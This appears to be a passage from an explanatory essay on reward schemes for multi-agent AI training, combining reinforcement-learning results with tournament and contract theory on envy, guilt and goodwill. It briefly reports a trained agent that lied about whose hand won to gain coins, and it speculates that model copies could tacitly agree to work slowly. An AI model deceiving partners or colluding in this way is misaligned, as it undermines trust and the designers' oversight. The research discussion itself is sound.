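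The third, Trust-and-Split, lets the players talk. In each round they divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. If both ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If they give all ten to the player who values them more, the average is 50.

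Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families greedy in all three games. Some cooperated at first but stopped as training continued. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands to each other truthfully but still requested all the coins.

A pure team reward fixed this, but only among agents trained the same way. The remedy Piche and colleagues propose, Advantage Alignment, makes an agent's concern for its partner depend on how the game has gone. They adapted it from earlier work on small neural networks. At step t, the method replaces agent 1's advantage A¹ₜ with

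A¹ₜ + w · γ · A²ₜ · Σ γ^(t−k) · A¹ₖ

where A²ₜ is the partner's advantage at that step, γ is the discount factor, w is a weight the designer chooses, and the sum runs over agent 1's advantages at all earlier steps k. It works like a prosocial weight that changes sign. Ignoring discounting, with w = 1, suppose a generous offer has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the offer scores −1 + 2 = +1 and training encourages it. If they add up to −2, it scores −3 and training discourages it. The agent learns something like tit for tat, cooperating with partners that cooperate and retaliating against those that don't.

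The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B, over eight training runs.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Same | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Pure team reward | Same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Pure team reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
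| Advantage Alignment | Pure team reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on a team reward did best together and worst against a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did somewhat less well together but were better protected against greedy partners, and they took some advantage of partners that always cooperated. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. The same training against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, produced an agent that sometimes misstated whose hand had won to get more coins.

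The study also tests the choice of opponents separately from the objective. The full method sometimes drew the opponent from a buffer of past agents. In the item-splitting game, removing the buffer lowered the average reward from 111 to 83, which is what greedy agents get. But when the researchers kept the buffer and set w to 0, every run in all three games turned greedy. Past opponents helped keep cooperation stable once the objective supported it, but did not produce it on their own.

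The remedy is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs still ended in greedy play, and training broke down in all three attempts with another model, Olmo3 7B. The method also requires the partner's advantages during training, which are available only when the designer trains both agents.

### From zero-sum games to other games

Many self-play methods for language models use zero-sum games because the winner is easy to determine. It is less clear how this training affects behaviour in games where agents could also cooperate. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used two training games. In Taboo, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess it first. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The second game is cooperative, with a speaker helping a listener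 identify an object. They first trained models to imitate example dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven other games, including auctions and a dilemma about sharing a restaurant bill.

| Average score on the seven games | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52 | 57.7 |
| Taboo, imitation only | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Taboo, imitation and standard reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 59.9 |
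| Both games, imitation and standard reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 62.1 |

The paper reports 51.5 as Qwen's score before training, but the seven scores it lists average 57.7, so the gain is much smaller than it appears. For Llama, nearly all of the improvement came from imitating dialogues and almost none from competing. A new method that accounts for the other player's next update did better, reaching 59.1 for Llama and 61.7 for Qwen after training on Taboo.

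Skill therefore carries over to some extent, but the tests measure how well a model does for itself, not whether competing at Taboo makes it more or less willing to help another agent. A designer could test that directly by having models play Trust-and-Split before and after training on Taboo and comparing the pair's total.

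## Choosing between team and rank rewards for a given kind of concern

A designer who knows how much the agents care about each other's results can choose a reward scheme that uses that concern. Economists have worked out the best choice for two workers who have separate tasks and can't help or harm each other. The schemes differ there only in how they interact with luck and with the workers' concern for each other.

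### Envy, guilt and the prize gap

Suppose two agents compete for prizes W₁ and W₂, with a gap of S = W₁ − W₂, and compare their prizes by the Fehr–Schmidt formula. The winner is ahead by S, so its utility before effort is W₁ − βS. The loser is behind by S, so its utility is W₂ − αS. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth

S − βS + αS = S(1 + α − β)

Envy makes losing worse, and guilt makes winning less attractive. A status seeker's negative β adds to the incentive to win instead.

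In the earlier orchard contest, a gap of 20 made agents with no concern for each other aim for 10 apples, the efficient amount. The effort penalty in that example makes effort proportional to the value of winning.

| Type of agent | α | β | 1 + α − β | Apples each aims for when S = 20 | Gap needed for 10 apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Inequity averse | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 16 |
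| Status seeking | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 17.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-7B estimates | 0.454 | 0.542 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 21.9 |

The Gemma estimates are doubtful for the reasons given earlier, but they show that a rank reward can lose strength when guilt exceeds envy.

If the designer writes α and β into the objectives of two such agents, effort changes just as it would with a larger or smaller prize gap, so adding envy to a two-agent contest achieves nothing that a bigger prize would not. The formula is more useful when the agents already care about each other's payoffs and the designer has to allow for it.

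In larger groups, envy and guilt no longer have equal weight. With one prize and n agents, the winner is ahead of everyone else, but each loser is behind only one agent. Because the Fehr–Schmidt formula divides by the number of comparisons, winning is worth S(1 + α/(n − 1) − β). In a group of five, the factor multiplying S is 0.875 for the inequity-averse agents from the table, so their concern weakens the contest, although it strengthened the two-agent one. Penalising only the agent in last place makes their concern strengthen the contest again, because that agent is behind everyone else. Avoiding last place is worth S(1 + α − β/(n − 1)), a factor of about 1.44.

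### What tournament theory adds

The two-agent formula comes from *Envy and Compassion in Tournaments*, in which Grund and Sliwka (2002) add the Fehr–Schmidt utility to Lazear and Rosen's model. They assume that envy is stronger than guilt, so inequity-averse workers try harder than self-interested ones for the same prizes.

The employer still does worse with inequity-averse workers than with self-interested ones once it has to persuade them to take part. Each worker expects to end up either envious or guilty, and the employer must compensate them for both possibilities. For two workers, this adds (α + β)S to total pay. The extra motivation from inequity aversion doesn't offset this, because the employer could get any level of effort from self-interested workers by widening the pay gap.

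In the orchards, the compensation is large. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the employer must widen the gap by 1.6 to get one more apple from each worker. This adds 1.2 to the compensation, and the two extra apples are worth only 2. Once the cost of effort is included, the employer does best with a gap of 6.4, at which each worker aims for 4 apples instead of 10. For the status seekers in the table, the best level is about 8.6 apples per worker, because their pleasure in winning offsets half of their envy. If that pleasure were stronger than their envy, the employer would want more than 10 from each.

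Most AI agents in training cannot refuse to take part, so their designer can use the smaller gap without compensating them. If an agent can decline a task, the designer has to compensate it for taking part.

In Grund and Sliwka's model, the employer never gains from workers' inequity aversion when it can set the prizes freely. *Inequity Aversion in Tournament* adds a cost of assessing performance. With that cost, the employer can gain from envy between workers when assessment is expensive, but never from empathy.

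If the prizes stay fixed, envy also increases sabotage by the same factor as it increases effort. With the effort penalties used earlier, agents with no concern spoiled 5 of each other's apples at a prize gap of 20, while the status seekers would spoil 8.75. Reducing the gap to 11.4 brings them back to picking 10 and spoiling 5, which removes the extra sabotage but not the sabotage that any rank reward encourages.

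When one contestant is more envious than the other, it tries harder. If agent A has the inequity-averse weights and B has no concern, a gap of 20 leads A to aim for about 12 apples and B for about 9.6, and A wins about 62 per cent of the time. A designer who then copies the winner selects for envy, even though both agents are equally skilled.

Grund and Sliwka also consider how a firm can weaken workers' comparisons with each other. They assume that promoting a worker over former colleagues causes more guilt in the worker and more envy in the colleagues than promoting the worker into another department. If the prizes are fixed, workers put in more effort when the promotion is within the department. If workers can refuse the job, promoting into another department costs the firm less. A designer could try something similar by showing or hiding the other agents' rewards.

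### Agents that compare payoffs

The prize-gap formula assumes that agents compare prizes. If they compare apples instead, as the agents trained by Hughes and colleagues did, envy and guilt no longer grow with S. In separate orchards with equal effort, each agent is behind half the time and ahead the other half. On average, one more apple therefore reduces envy by α/2 and increases guilt by β/2, a net gain of (α − β)/2. For the inequity-averse agents, the gain is 0.125, which raises the target from 10 apples to 11.25 rather than 12.5.

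The same 0.125 applies under an individual reward or a team reward, because the harvests are the same however the designer uses them. So when tasks are separate, concern about payoffs gives no reason to prefer one scheme over another. The results below apply to agents that compare rewards.

### Itoh's two workers

A tournament always has a winner and a loser, but Itoh also allows contracts that pay both workers or neither. Each worker's project succeeds with probability p₁ if the worker makes an effort and p₀ if not. Effort costs c, wages can't be negative, and, given the workers' efforts, the two projects succeed or fail independently. Itoh proves that the employer has no reason to pay a worker whose own project fails, so the employer only has to choose T, the pay each worker gets if both succeed, and R, the pay a worker gets for succeeding alone.

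| Outcome | A's pay | B's pay | A's utility before effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | T | T | T |
| Only A succeeds | R | 0 | R − βR |
| Only B succeeds | 0 | R | −αR |
| Both fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T is larger than R in a team contract and smaller than R in a relative performance contract. The guilt weight is written β here and αγ in Itoh.

Suppose B works. If B's project succeeds, A's success changes A's utility from −αR to T. If B's project fails, A's success changes it from 0 to (1 − β)R. Success is therefore worth, on average,

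p₁(T + αR) + (1 − p₁)(1 − β)R

The contract has to satisfy two constraints. Under the incentive constraint, p₁ − p₀ times this amount must be at least c, or A will not work. Under the participation constraint, A must do at least as well as by refusing the job, which is worth zero:

p₁²T + p₁(1 − p₁)(1 − α − β)R ≥ c

The employer looks for the cheapest contract that meets both. Spending one unit of expected pay on T adds 1/p₁ to the value of success. Spending it on R adds

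[1 − β + αp₁/(1 − p₁)]/p₁

R is the better use of the money if αp₁/(1 − p₁) is greater than β. This gives Itoh's three cases:

- If β/α is greater than p₁/(1 − p₁), a pure team reward is best, with R = 0.
- If β/α is smaller than that and the participation constraint is already satisfied, a pure relative reward is best, with T = 0.
- If β/α is smaller but the participation constraint binds, the best contract combines the two kinds of pay.

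Envy motivates a worker who might fail when the colleague succeeds, so it matters more when success is common, while guilt discourages a worker who might succeed when the colleague fails, so it matters more when success is rare. A pure team reward is best when p₁ is below β/(α + β). This threshold is one third if guilt is half as strong as envy, and one half if they are equally strong.

The best scheme for an agent can therefore change as the agent improves. For an agent with α = 0.3 and β = 0.15, a team reward is best while it succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a relative reward is best once it succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

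### A worked example

If p₁ = 0.4, p₀ = 0.2 and c = 1, the threshold for β/α is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With α = 0.3, a pure team reward is best when β is above 0.2.

| Workers | R under a relative scheme | Expected total pay, relative | Expected total pay, team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (α = β = 0) | 8.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Status seeking (α = 0.3, β = −0.15) | 6.17 | 2.96 | 4.00 |
| Inequity averse (α = 0.3, β = 0.15) | 7.94 | 3.81 | 4.00 |
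| More guilt (α = 0.3, β = 0.27) | 8.96 | 4.30 | 4.00 |

The team scheme pays each worker 12.5 when both succeed. The contract behind the 4.30 in the last row meets only the incentive constraint. Workers with this much envy and guilt would refuse it, and a relative scheme they would accept costs 4.65.

For self-interested workers, every scheme in the table costs the same as paying each worker 5 for success regardless of the colleague's result. Even a slight concern about the colleague's payoff makes the costs differ, but only slightly. With α = 0.03 and β = 0.015, the relative scheme costs 3.98 instead of 4.00.

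The mixed case doesn't occur at α = 0.3, but it does with stronger envy. At α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the best contract pays each worker 5 for succeeding alone and 4.375 if both succeed, at a total cost of 3.80. With β = −0.25 instead, it pays 5 and 0.625, at a total cost of 2.60. The team pay compensates workers for the unpleasant comparison. If envy is strong enough, the team pay can exceed the pay for succeeding alone. For status seekers with α = 0.7 and β = −0.1, the best contract pays 4.11 if both succeed and 3.57 for succeeding alone.

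Two of Itoh's assumptions don't fit AI agents well, because the agents' rewards can be negative and the designer doesn't pay for them. A saving in expected pay therefore has no value in itself, but the same calculation shows how strong an incentive each scheme provides for a given average reward. If the expected total reward is held at 4, working raises a status seeker's expected utility by 1.35 under the relative scheme and by 1 under the team scheme. For the workers with more guilt, the increase under the relative scheme is 0.93. The designer could make up any of these differences by scaling up the rewards, unless their range is fixed.

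If the agents can't refuse a task, the participation constraint also disappears, and there is no longer a reason to mix in team pay. For the workers with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a pure relative scheme would then need an expected total of only 3.69, but each worker would be worse off than with no task.

### Why a pure team reward is unaffected by envy and guilt

A pure team reward leaves no gap between the agents' rewards, which is why the team column in the table never changes.

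The designer can therefore set a team reward without measuring the agents' concern, but needs an accurate estimate of it to set a relative reward. Suppose the designer believes that β is −0.15 and sets R at 6.17, but β is actually 0.15. Working then gains the agent only 0.78 and costs it 1, so the agent stops working.

However, Itoh's team scheme pays only if both projects succeed. If B is idle, A's effort is worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 12.5 = 0.5, which is less than its cost. So when both agents are idle, neither has a reason to start working, as with the all-or-nothing bonus described earlier. The relative scheme for workers with α = 0.3 and β = 0.15 avoids this problem, because working is worth about 1.17 to A even if B is idle.

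A designer can keep the team reward and avoid the trap by giving both agents 5 for each success, whichever agent achieves it. Working then raises an agent's reward by 0.2 × 5 = 1 whatever the other agent does, which is just enough to cover the effort. This doubles the expected total reward to 8.00, but a designer, unlike an employer, has little reason to object.

*Optimal Incentive Contracts under Inequity Aversion* (Englmaier and Wambach, 2005) gives another argument for team pay. It describes team pay as insurance against the discomfort of being ahead of or behind a co-worker, which can make it worthwhile even if the tasks are independent. In this model, a worker's dislike of inequality grows faster than the gap. Itoh's model is more favourable to relative pay because the dislike grows only in proportion to the gap.

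### Goodwill is different from guilt

Guilt and goodwill both make an agent less eager to win, but their effects differ under a team reward. An agent with goodwill puts a prosocial weight w on the other agent's reward. If winning a contest is worth S to a selfish agent, it is worth S(1 − w) to this one, because it counts its rival's loss against its own gain. A weight of 0.5 therefore halves the incentive to win. Under a team reward, success rewards both agents, so it is worth 1 + w times as much to an agent with goodwill as to a selfish one.

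With w = 0.5, the team scheme in the worked example needs an expected total of 2.67, while the relative scheme needs 6.00. This difference is much larger than any in the table for envy and guilt. A designer should therefore find out which of the two kinds of concern an agent has, using the choices described earlier in which the agent is never ahead.

### When agents also compare effort

So far, the workers have compared only their pay. Itoh also considers workers who compare pay minus the cost of effort, c. Under a team reward, both workers get the same pay, so an idle worker is always ahead of a working colleague by c. With a guilt weight of β, guilt lowers the idle worker's payoff by βc, so the team scheme needs to provide only a fraction 1 − β of the usual incentive.

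In the worked example, the team scheme costs 4(1 − β), which falls from 4.00 at β = 0 to 2.92 at β = 0.27 and 2.00 at β = 0.5. The last figure equals the two workers' total cost of effort, and the participation constraint keeps the scheme's cost from falling any lower. Status seekers enjoy idling while the other works, so the scheme costs more with them, reaching 4.60 at β = −0.15.

The relative scheme benefits less from guilt over effort. When an idle worker fails and the colleague succeeds, the idle worker is behind by less than before because the colleague has put in effort, and this weakens the envy that the scheme relies on. At α = 0.3, the value of β above which a team reward is best falls from 0.20 to about 0.07. For inequity-averse workers with β = 0.15, the best scheme therefore changes from relative pay to team pay, which now costs 3.40 instead of 3.79. Relative pay is still best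 for status seekers with β = −0.15.

Gill and Stone (2010), in *Fairness and Desert in Tournaments*, analyse contestants who care about getting what they deserve, given how hard each has worked. If this concern is strong enough, identical contestants choose different levels of effort, so a designer can't assume that a fair contest will make both work equally hard.

In Itoh's model, a designer who can choose the agents' weights as well as the scheme can get the effort at the lowest possible cost of 2.00 in two ways. One is a relative scheme, with some team pay if needed, for very competitive agents (α of at least 0.6 and β equal to −α). The other is a team reward for agents that compare effort and have β of at least 0.5. Itoh attributes the success of competitive agents partly to the model's lack of productive interaction. When agents can sabotage each other, a designer has good reason to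 choose agents that feel guilt over agents that seek status.

### Inequality that is threatened but never occurs

In Itoh's model, projects can fail despite effort, so relative pay sometimes leaves one hard-working agent with nothing. If the designer can see who worked, the contract can avoid this. Rey Biel (2004), in *Inequity Aversion and Team Incentives*, analyses two workers whose effort is observable and whose output does not depend on luck. The employer promises similar pay if both work and very unequal pay if one idles. The threat motivates both to work, so the unequal pay never occurs.

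For example, suppose two workers produce 10 units together or 5 alone, and working costs each of them 2. Each has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 and compares pay minus the cost of working. If one idles, the employer gives all 5 units to the one who worked. The idler is then behind by 5 − 2 = 3 and loses 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in utility. If both work for 0.5, each gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so anything slightly above 0.5 is enough to keep both working. Self-interested workers would each need 2.

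In general, each worker's pay is c − α(q − c), where c is the cost of effort and q is what one worker produces alone. The employer relies on envy when α(q − c) is at least βc. When effort costs more, guilt can be the stronger threat. With c = 4, envy would lower an idler's payoff by 0.5, while guilt that the colleague had worked for nothing would lower it by 1.

The employer can't threaten both workers with guilt, because then neither would be willing to start working alone, and both might idle. Instead, it threatens one with guilt and pays them 3.2, and threatens the other with envy and pays them 3.6, rather than paying each 4. In an example with these levels of output and effort, Rey Biel calculates that an employer who ignored inequity aversion could lose profits of up to 40 per cent of output.

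With status seekers, the employer uses only the envy threat, since an idler who came out ahead would enjoy it.

The workers end up worse off than if neither had worked, so Rey Biel has to assume that they don't leave. Both would also prefer to idle together, but the contract prevents this by making it attractive for one to work while the other idles. In the first example, a worker who does this gets 5, for a utility of 5 − 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 2.25 instead of zero.

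A similar rule for trained agents would combine a team reward with a penalty for proven idling. But a learner that starts from random weights can't respond to a penalty it has never experienced. It would experience the unequal rewards often early in training, when agents idle by accident, and rarely once both work. If it explores too little after that, it could forget the effect of idling. A language model could also read the rule in its instructions, but it is unknown whether it would respond as Rey Biel's workers do.

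### Relative pay on a fruit farm

Under relative pay, workers who know each other may do the opposite of what the theory of envy predicts. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compared two pay schemes for pickers on a fruit farm. A worker who picked more fruit lowered the others' pay under the relative scheme but did not affect it under piece rates. The average worker was at least 50 per cent more productive under piece rates.

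Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the workers limited their effort partly because it harmed others, especially friends. In the orchard model, a prosocial weight of one third would have the same effect, because it reduces the incentive, and with it the effort, to two thirds. But the workers limited their effort only when they could watch each other. Pure goodwill would not depend on being seen, so part of the effect was probably an unspoken agreement to work slowly, which workers could enforce because they could see who broke it.

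*Social Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) later found that friends can affect productivity even when nobody's work affects anyone else's pay. Workers picked more next to friends who were more able than they were, and less next to friends who were less able. Inequity aversion would produce this pattern, because envy speeds up the worker who is behind and guilt slows down the one who is ahead. A wish to keep pace with friends would also produce it.

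In a review of field evidence, Ashraf and Bandiera (2018) warn that incentives that create inequality among peers might discourage the least productive workers. Grund and Sliwka's model instead predicts that such incentives make equally able workers try harder, out of envy.

The fruit farm study is the best evidence here of how people respond, but it compares relative pay with individual pay, not with team pay, and it can't show how AI agents would behave. Copies of one language model that exchange messages can watch each other more closely than fruit pickers can, so they at least have the means to agree to work slowly. Training on a relative reward would work against goodwill, because an agent that holds back loses to one that doesn't, but not necessarily against an agreement that all the agents keep.

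### Matching the scheme to the concern

Unless otherwise noted, the table covers two agents that have separate tasks and compare their rewards. If the agents can help each other, that is a further reason to choose a team reward. If they can harm each other, that is a further reason to avoid a rank reward.

| Kind of concern | Suggested scheme | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | Individual reward | Itoh proves that the schemes cost the same for workers. An individual reward also avoids noise from the other agent. |
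| Status seeking (α positive, β negative) | Rank or relative reward, with a smaller prize gap | Proved for workers, inferred for trained agents |
| Inequity aversion with β/α below p₁/(1 − p₁) | Relative reward, with some team reward if agents can refuse the task | Proved for workers, inferred for trained agents |
| Inequity aversion with β/α above p₁/(1 − p₁) | Pure team reward | Proved for workers, inferred for trained agents |
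| Inequity aversion, and agents also compare effort | Pure team reward unless guilt is very weak | Proved for workers with enough guilt, inferred for trained agents |
| Goodwill (a positive prosocial weight) | Team reward | Follows from the utility formula. The fruit farm adds field evidence against relative pay. |
| Envy or guilt about payoffs instead of rewards | No preference between schemes on this ground | Follows from the utility formula for equally able agents |
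| Unknown, or different for each agent | Pure team reward | Envy and guilt about rewards have no effect when all rewards are equal |

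## Adjusting the choice for luck, visible effort and training

In Itoh's main model, each project succeeds or fails independently of the other. Agents in one environment usually share some luck, such as a frost that hits both orchards, and this is the standard argument for relative reward. In *Relative performance or team evaluation?* (Bartling, 2011), workers' concern for each other can outweigh that argument, making a team reward best even when their luck is positively correlated.

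### Two weights and three forces

Bartling's employer pays each of two workers according to both results:

A's pay = r + v · (A's result) + u · (B's result)

The reward is a team reward when u is positive, a relative reward when u is negative, and a pure team reward when u = v. Each result is effort plus luck. In the numerical case, each worker's luck has variance 1, and luck has a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the workers. Effort e lowers the worker's utility by e²/2, so the efficient level is 1. The workers dislike risk, so variable pay lowers their utility by half its variance. They also compare pay by the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

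Three things determine the best u, and the first is luck. The variance of A's pay is v² + u² + 2ρuv, which is smallest at u = −ρv when v is fixed. For example, if v = 1 and ρ = ½, subtracting half of B's result cancels as much of the shared luck as possible.

Inequality pulls the other way. The gap between the workers' pay is (v − u) times the gap between their results, so raising u towards v shrinks it. If both work equally hard, each expects to lose

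(α + β) · (v − u) · √((1 − ρ)/π)

The last force is the incentive that comes from comparison. One more unit of effort moves A's pay ahead by v − u relative to B's, and each unit of lead is worth (α − β)/2 on average, as in the orchards. A's effort is therefore

e = v + (v − u)(α − β)/2

If envy is stronger than guilt, a lower u makes both workers try harder.

The employer has to pay enough for the workers to accept the job, so it ends up covering their effort, their risk and their expected inequality. It chooses v and u to maximise output minus all three. At the best u, a small change makes no difference to this total, which gives

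u = −ρv + (α + β)√((1 − ρ)/π) − (1 − e)(α − β)/2

The three terms represent the three forces, in order. When envy and guilt are equal, the last term is zero, which leaves only the opposing effects of luck and inequality.

| Envy and guilt (α = β) | Weight on own result (v) | Weight on the other's result (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | −0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
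| 0.47 or more | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.3 the reward is already a weak team reward. A pure team reward is best at α = 3, though the formula reaches one at an α of only about 0.47. Effort equals v in this table, so it falls by more than half from top to bottom. Bartling likewise finds that incentives can be weaker for workers who care about each other than for self-interested ones.

Equal envy and guilt favour the team reward. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.15, the best weights are v = 0.43 and u = −0.08, so the best reward is still relative. For status seekers with β = −0.15, u falls back to −0.26, because competition motivates them and they expect to lose little from inequality.

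Itoh adds shared luck in a simpler way. With probability q, conditions are so good that both projects succeed whatever the workers do. A relative scheme that pays only for succeeding alone pays nothing in that event, so its expected cost does not depend on q. A team scheme pays both workers for the good luck. In the earlier worked example, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.27, the team scheme cost 4.00 and the relative one 4.30. The team scheme's cost rises to 4.25 at q = 0.01 and 5.32 at q = 0.05. Its advantage was so small that, if the workers can't refuse the job, relative pay becomes cheaper once q passes about 1.2 per cent.

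### Agents that enjoy a lead as much as they mind a deficit

Some agents may care about relative pay without disliking inequality itself. *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance* (DeMarzo and Kaniel, 2016) models workers whose utility rises with their lead over the average colleague and falls at the same rate when they are behind. In the terms used here, β = −α. These workers are also risk averse about the comparison, so a volatile lead bothers them as much as volatile pay.

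A single employer can cancel this kind of concern exactly. Let w_A and w_B be the pay that would be best for two workers who didn't compare. The employer pays A

[(1 + α) · w_A + α · w_B] / (1 + 2α)

and pays B the mirror image. When A subtracts α times B's pay from 1 + α times its own, the w_B terms cancel and w_A is left. Each worker then has the same incentives and bears the same risk as a worker with no concern. Total pay doesn't change either.

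| α (with β = −α) | Weight on own result | Weight on the other's result | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

At α = 1 the contract looks like an individual reward, but the workers still experience a relative one because they do the subtraction themselves. Bartling's formula gives u = −0.26 for the same weights. The results differ because the two models treat risk differently. Bartling's workers dislike the average inequality they expect, which is zero on balance when β = −α. DeMarzo and Kaniel's workers dislike swings in their lead, which a relative reward makes larger.

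The cancellation doesn't depend on the shape of risk aversion or the distribution of luck. DeMarzo and Kaniel prove it for any utility function, provided that the comparison enters linearly and the employer can base one worker's pay on another's results.

It fails when several employers each pay their own workers. The later version of the work, *Contracting in Peer Networks* (2021), calls the result a rat race. Each employer ignores that raising its own worker's pay makes other firms' workers feel worse off, so all of them set incentives too high. With two workers, two employers and α = 1, effort is 1.14, twice the single employer's level and above the efficient level of 1. Profits fall because wages rise by more than output.

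Even a single employer may want to treat workers differently if some are more visible than others. Paying a worker whom many colleagues watch makes all those colleagues less satisfied, so the employer does better by shifting effort and pay towards less visible workers, although this makes production less efficient.

### When agents can see each other's effort

Agents that read each other's messages or token counts can often tell who is doing the work. They may then compare pay minus the cost of effort, as in Itoh's second version. Bartling's model can accommodate this too. One more unit of effort still moves A's pay ahead by v − u, but A also bears its cost, so the net lead grows by only v − u − e. Unless pay is always equal, effort becomes

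e = v − u · (α − β)/(2 + α − β)

Under a pure team reward, both workers always receive the same reward, so they can differ only in effort. A worker who does slightly more than the other falls behind and feels envy, while one who does slightly less gets ahead and feels guilt, so any common effort between v/(1 + α) and v/(1 − β) is stable. The table compares three fixed schemes.

| Scheme | Inequity averse (α = 0.3, β = 0.15), effort hidden | Same, effort visible | Status seeking (α = 0.3, β = −0.15), effort hidden | Same, effort visible |
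|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative (v = 0.57, u = −0.29) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Individual (v = 0.5, u = 0) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Pure team (v = u = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.22 |

Under the individual reward, making effort visible removes all of the extra incentive that comparison creates, because at the chosen effort, the pay from slightly more effort only just covers the cost of that effort. Some of the extra incentive remains under the relative reward because A's effort also lowers B's pay.

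For inequity-averse workers, a pure team reward may produce more effort when effort is visible, but only if they settle near the top of the range from 0.19 to 0.29. Itoh's finding that guilt over idling makes team pay cheaper depends on workers reaching that outcome. The formula gives no reason to expect 0.29 rather than 0.19, and learning agents that begin by idling might stop near the bottom. Status seekers do worse than 0.25 wherever they settle.

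### A designer who cares about the distribution

So far only the workers have cared about who gets what, but an employer may care too. Itoh considers an employer that has a single worker and dislikes earning more than that worker. An extra dollar of pay costs the employer a dollar and narrows the gap between them by two dollars, so if the employer loses more than half a dollar of utility for each dollar it is ahead, it shares the profit equally.

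Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Incentives With Other‐Regarding Principal and Agents*, extend this to two workers who also care about others. When effort and results vary continuously, a team contract is best if the employer is inequity averse or only mildly status seeking. A strongly status-seeking employer may prefer relative or individual pay if the workers' wages are far apart, and always chooses relative pay for workers who care only about themselves. These results hold only if the direct effect of wages on effort is not too strong. When effort and results have just two levels, as in Itoh's model, a sufficiently inequity-averse employer may instead choose an extreme form of individual pay.

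A preference for equality can also conflict with incentives. *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences* (Ray and Weretka, 2024) describes earlier work by Meyer and Mookherjee in which a social planner wants workers to end up with similar pay. The planner therefore avoids tournaments, and the workers have less reason to try.

Much of this may not apply to AI agents. Nobody spends a reward, so a designer has little reason to mind if one agent's reward is higher than another's. The designer may have reason to care about unequal payoffs when they reach people, for example when each agent collects something for its own user. A pure team reward gives every agent the same reward but can leave the payoffs very unequal, as it did for the pickers and cleaners in Cleanup. A designer who cares about how payoffs are divided among users would have to add equality of payoffs to the objective.

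### From hired agents to trained agents

All of these results concern workers who accept a job for money. Applying them to trained agents requires further inference from the contract formulas and from how training updates work, so the conclusions from here on are predictions that still need to be tested. Four differences between these workers and trained agents matter most.

| The theory's workers | Agents in training | Consequence |
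|---|---|---|
| Pay costs the employer money. | Reward costs the designer nothing. | A cheaper scheme is not a better one. |
| Workers can refuse the job. | Most agents cannot. | The designer need not compensate them for risk or inequality. |
| Many models assume that workers dislike risk. | Standard methods increase the average return. | Variable reward does not itself put an agent off. |
| The level of pay matters. | Many methods divide rewards by their standard deviation. | Scale matters only relative to other terms in the objective, such as an effort penalty. |

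Bartling's reason for using a team reward no longer applies given the second difference, because it depends on workers demanding more pay when they expect inequality. With α = β = 0.3, an agent's effort equals v, so a designer who wants an effort of 1 can set v = 1 and choose any u. The agent expects to lose about 0.48 to inequality at u = −1, 0.24 at u = 0 and nothing at u = 1. Small changes in its effort do not change this loss, so inequality lowers its average objective without affecting its behaviour.

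An important exception arises because trained agents also choose between safe and risky actions, whereas effort in Bartling's model changes only the average result. Suppose an agent with these weights and an individual reward (v = 1, u = 0) considers an action that raises its average result by 0.1 but also raises the standard deviation of the gap between the agents' results from 1 to 1.5. The added inequality lowers its expected utility by 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 it gains, so it avoids the action. A team reward would remove this excess caution, even for an agent that can't refuse the task.

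Itoh's incentive condition, by contrast, doesn't depend on the right to refuse. Envy and guilt change how much an agent gains by succeeding, and training reinforces that gain. Itoh separated the incentive condition from the participation constraint by ruling out negative wages. An employer who can't fine a failing worker has to promise a generous reward for success, so the job is usually worth taking. Without that limit, Itoh notes, the participation constraint would usually bind and weaken the effects on incentives.

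Ray and Weretka reach a similar result for workers who put a positive or negative weight on each other's utility. When participation isn't a concern, the employer pays the most in total to workers with no such weight, and pays less as the weight grows in either direction, because goodwill makes joint rewards more motivating and ill will makes competitive rewards more motivating. That saving matters little to a designer who can scale rewards.

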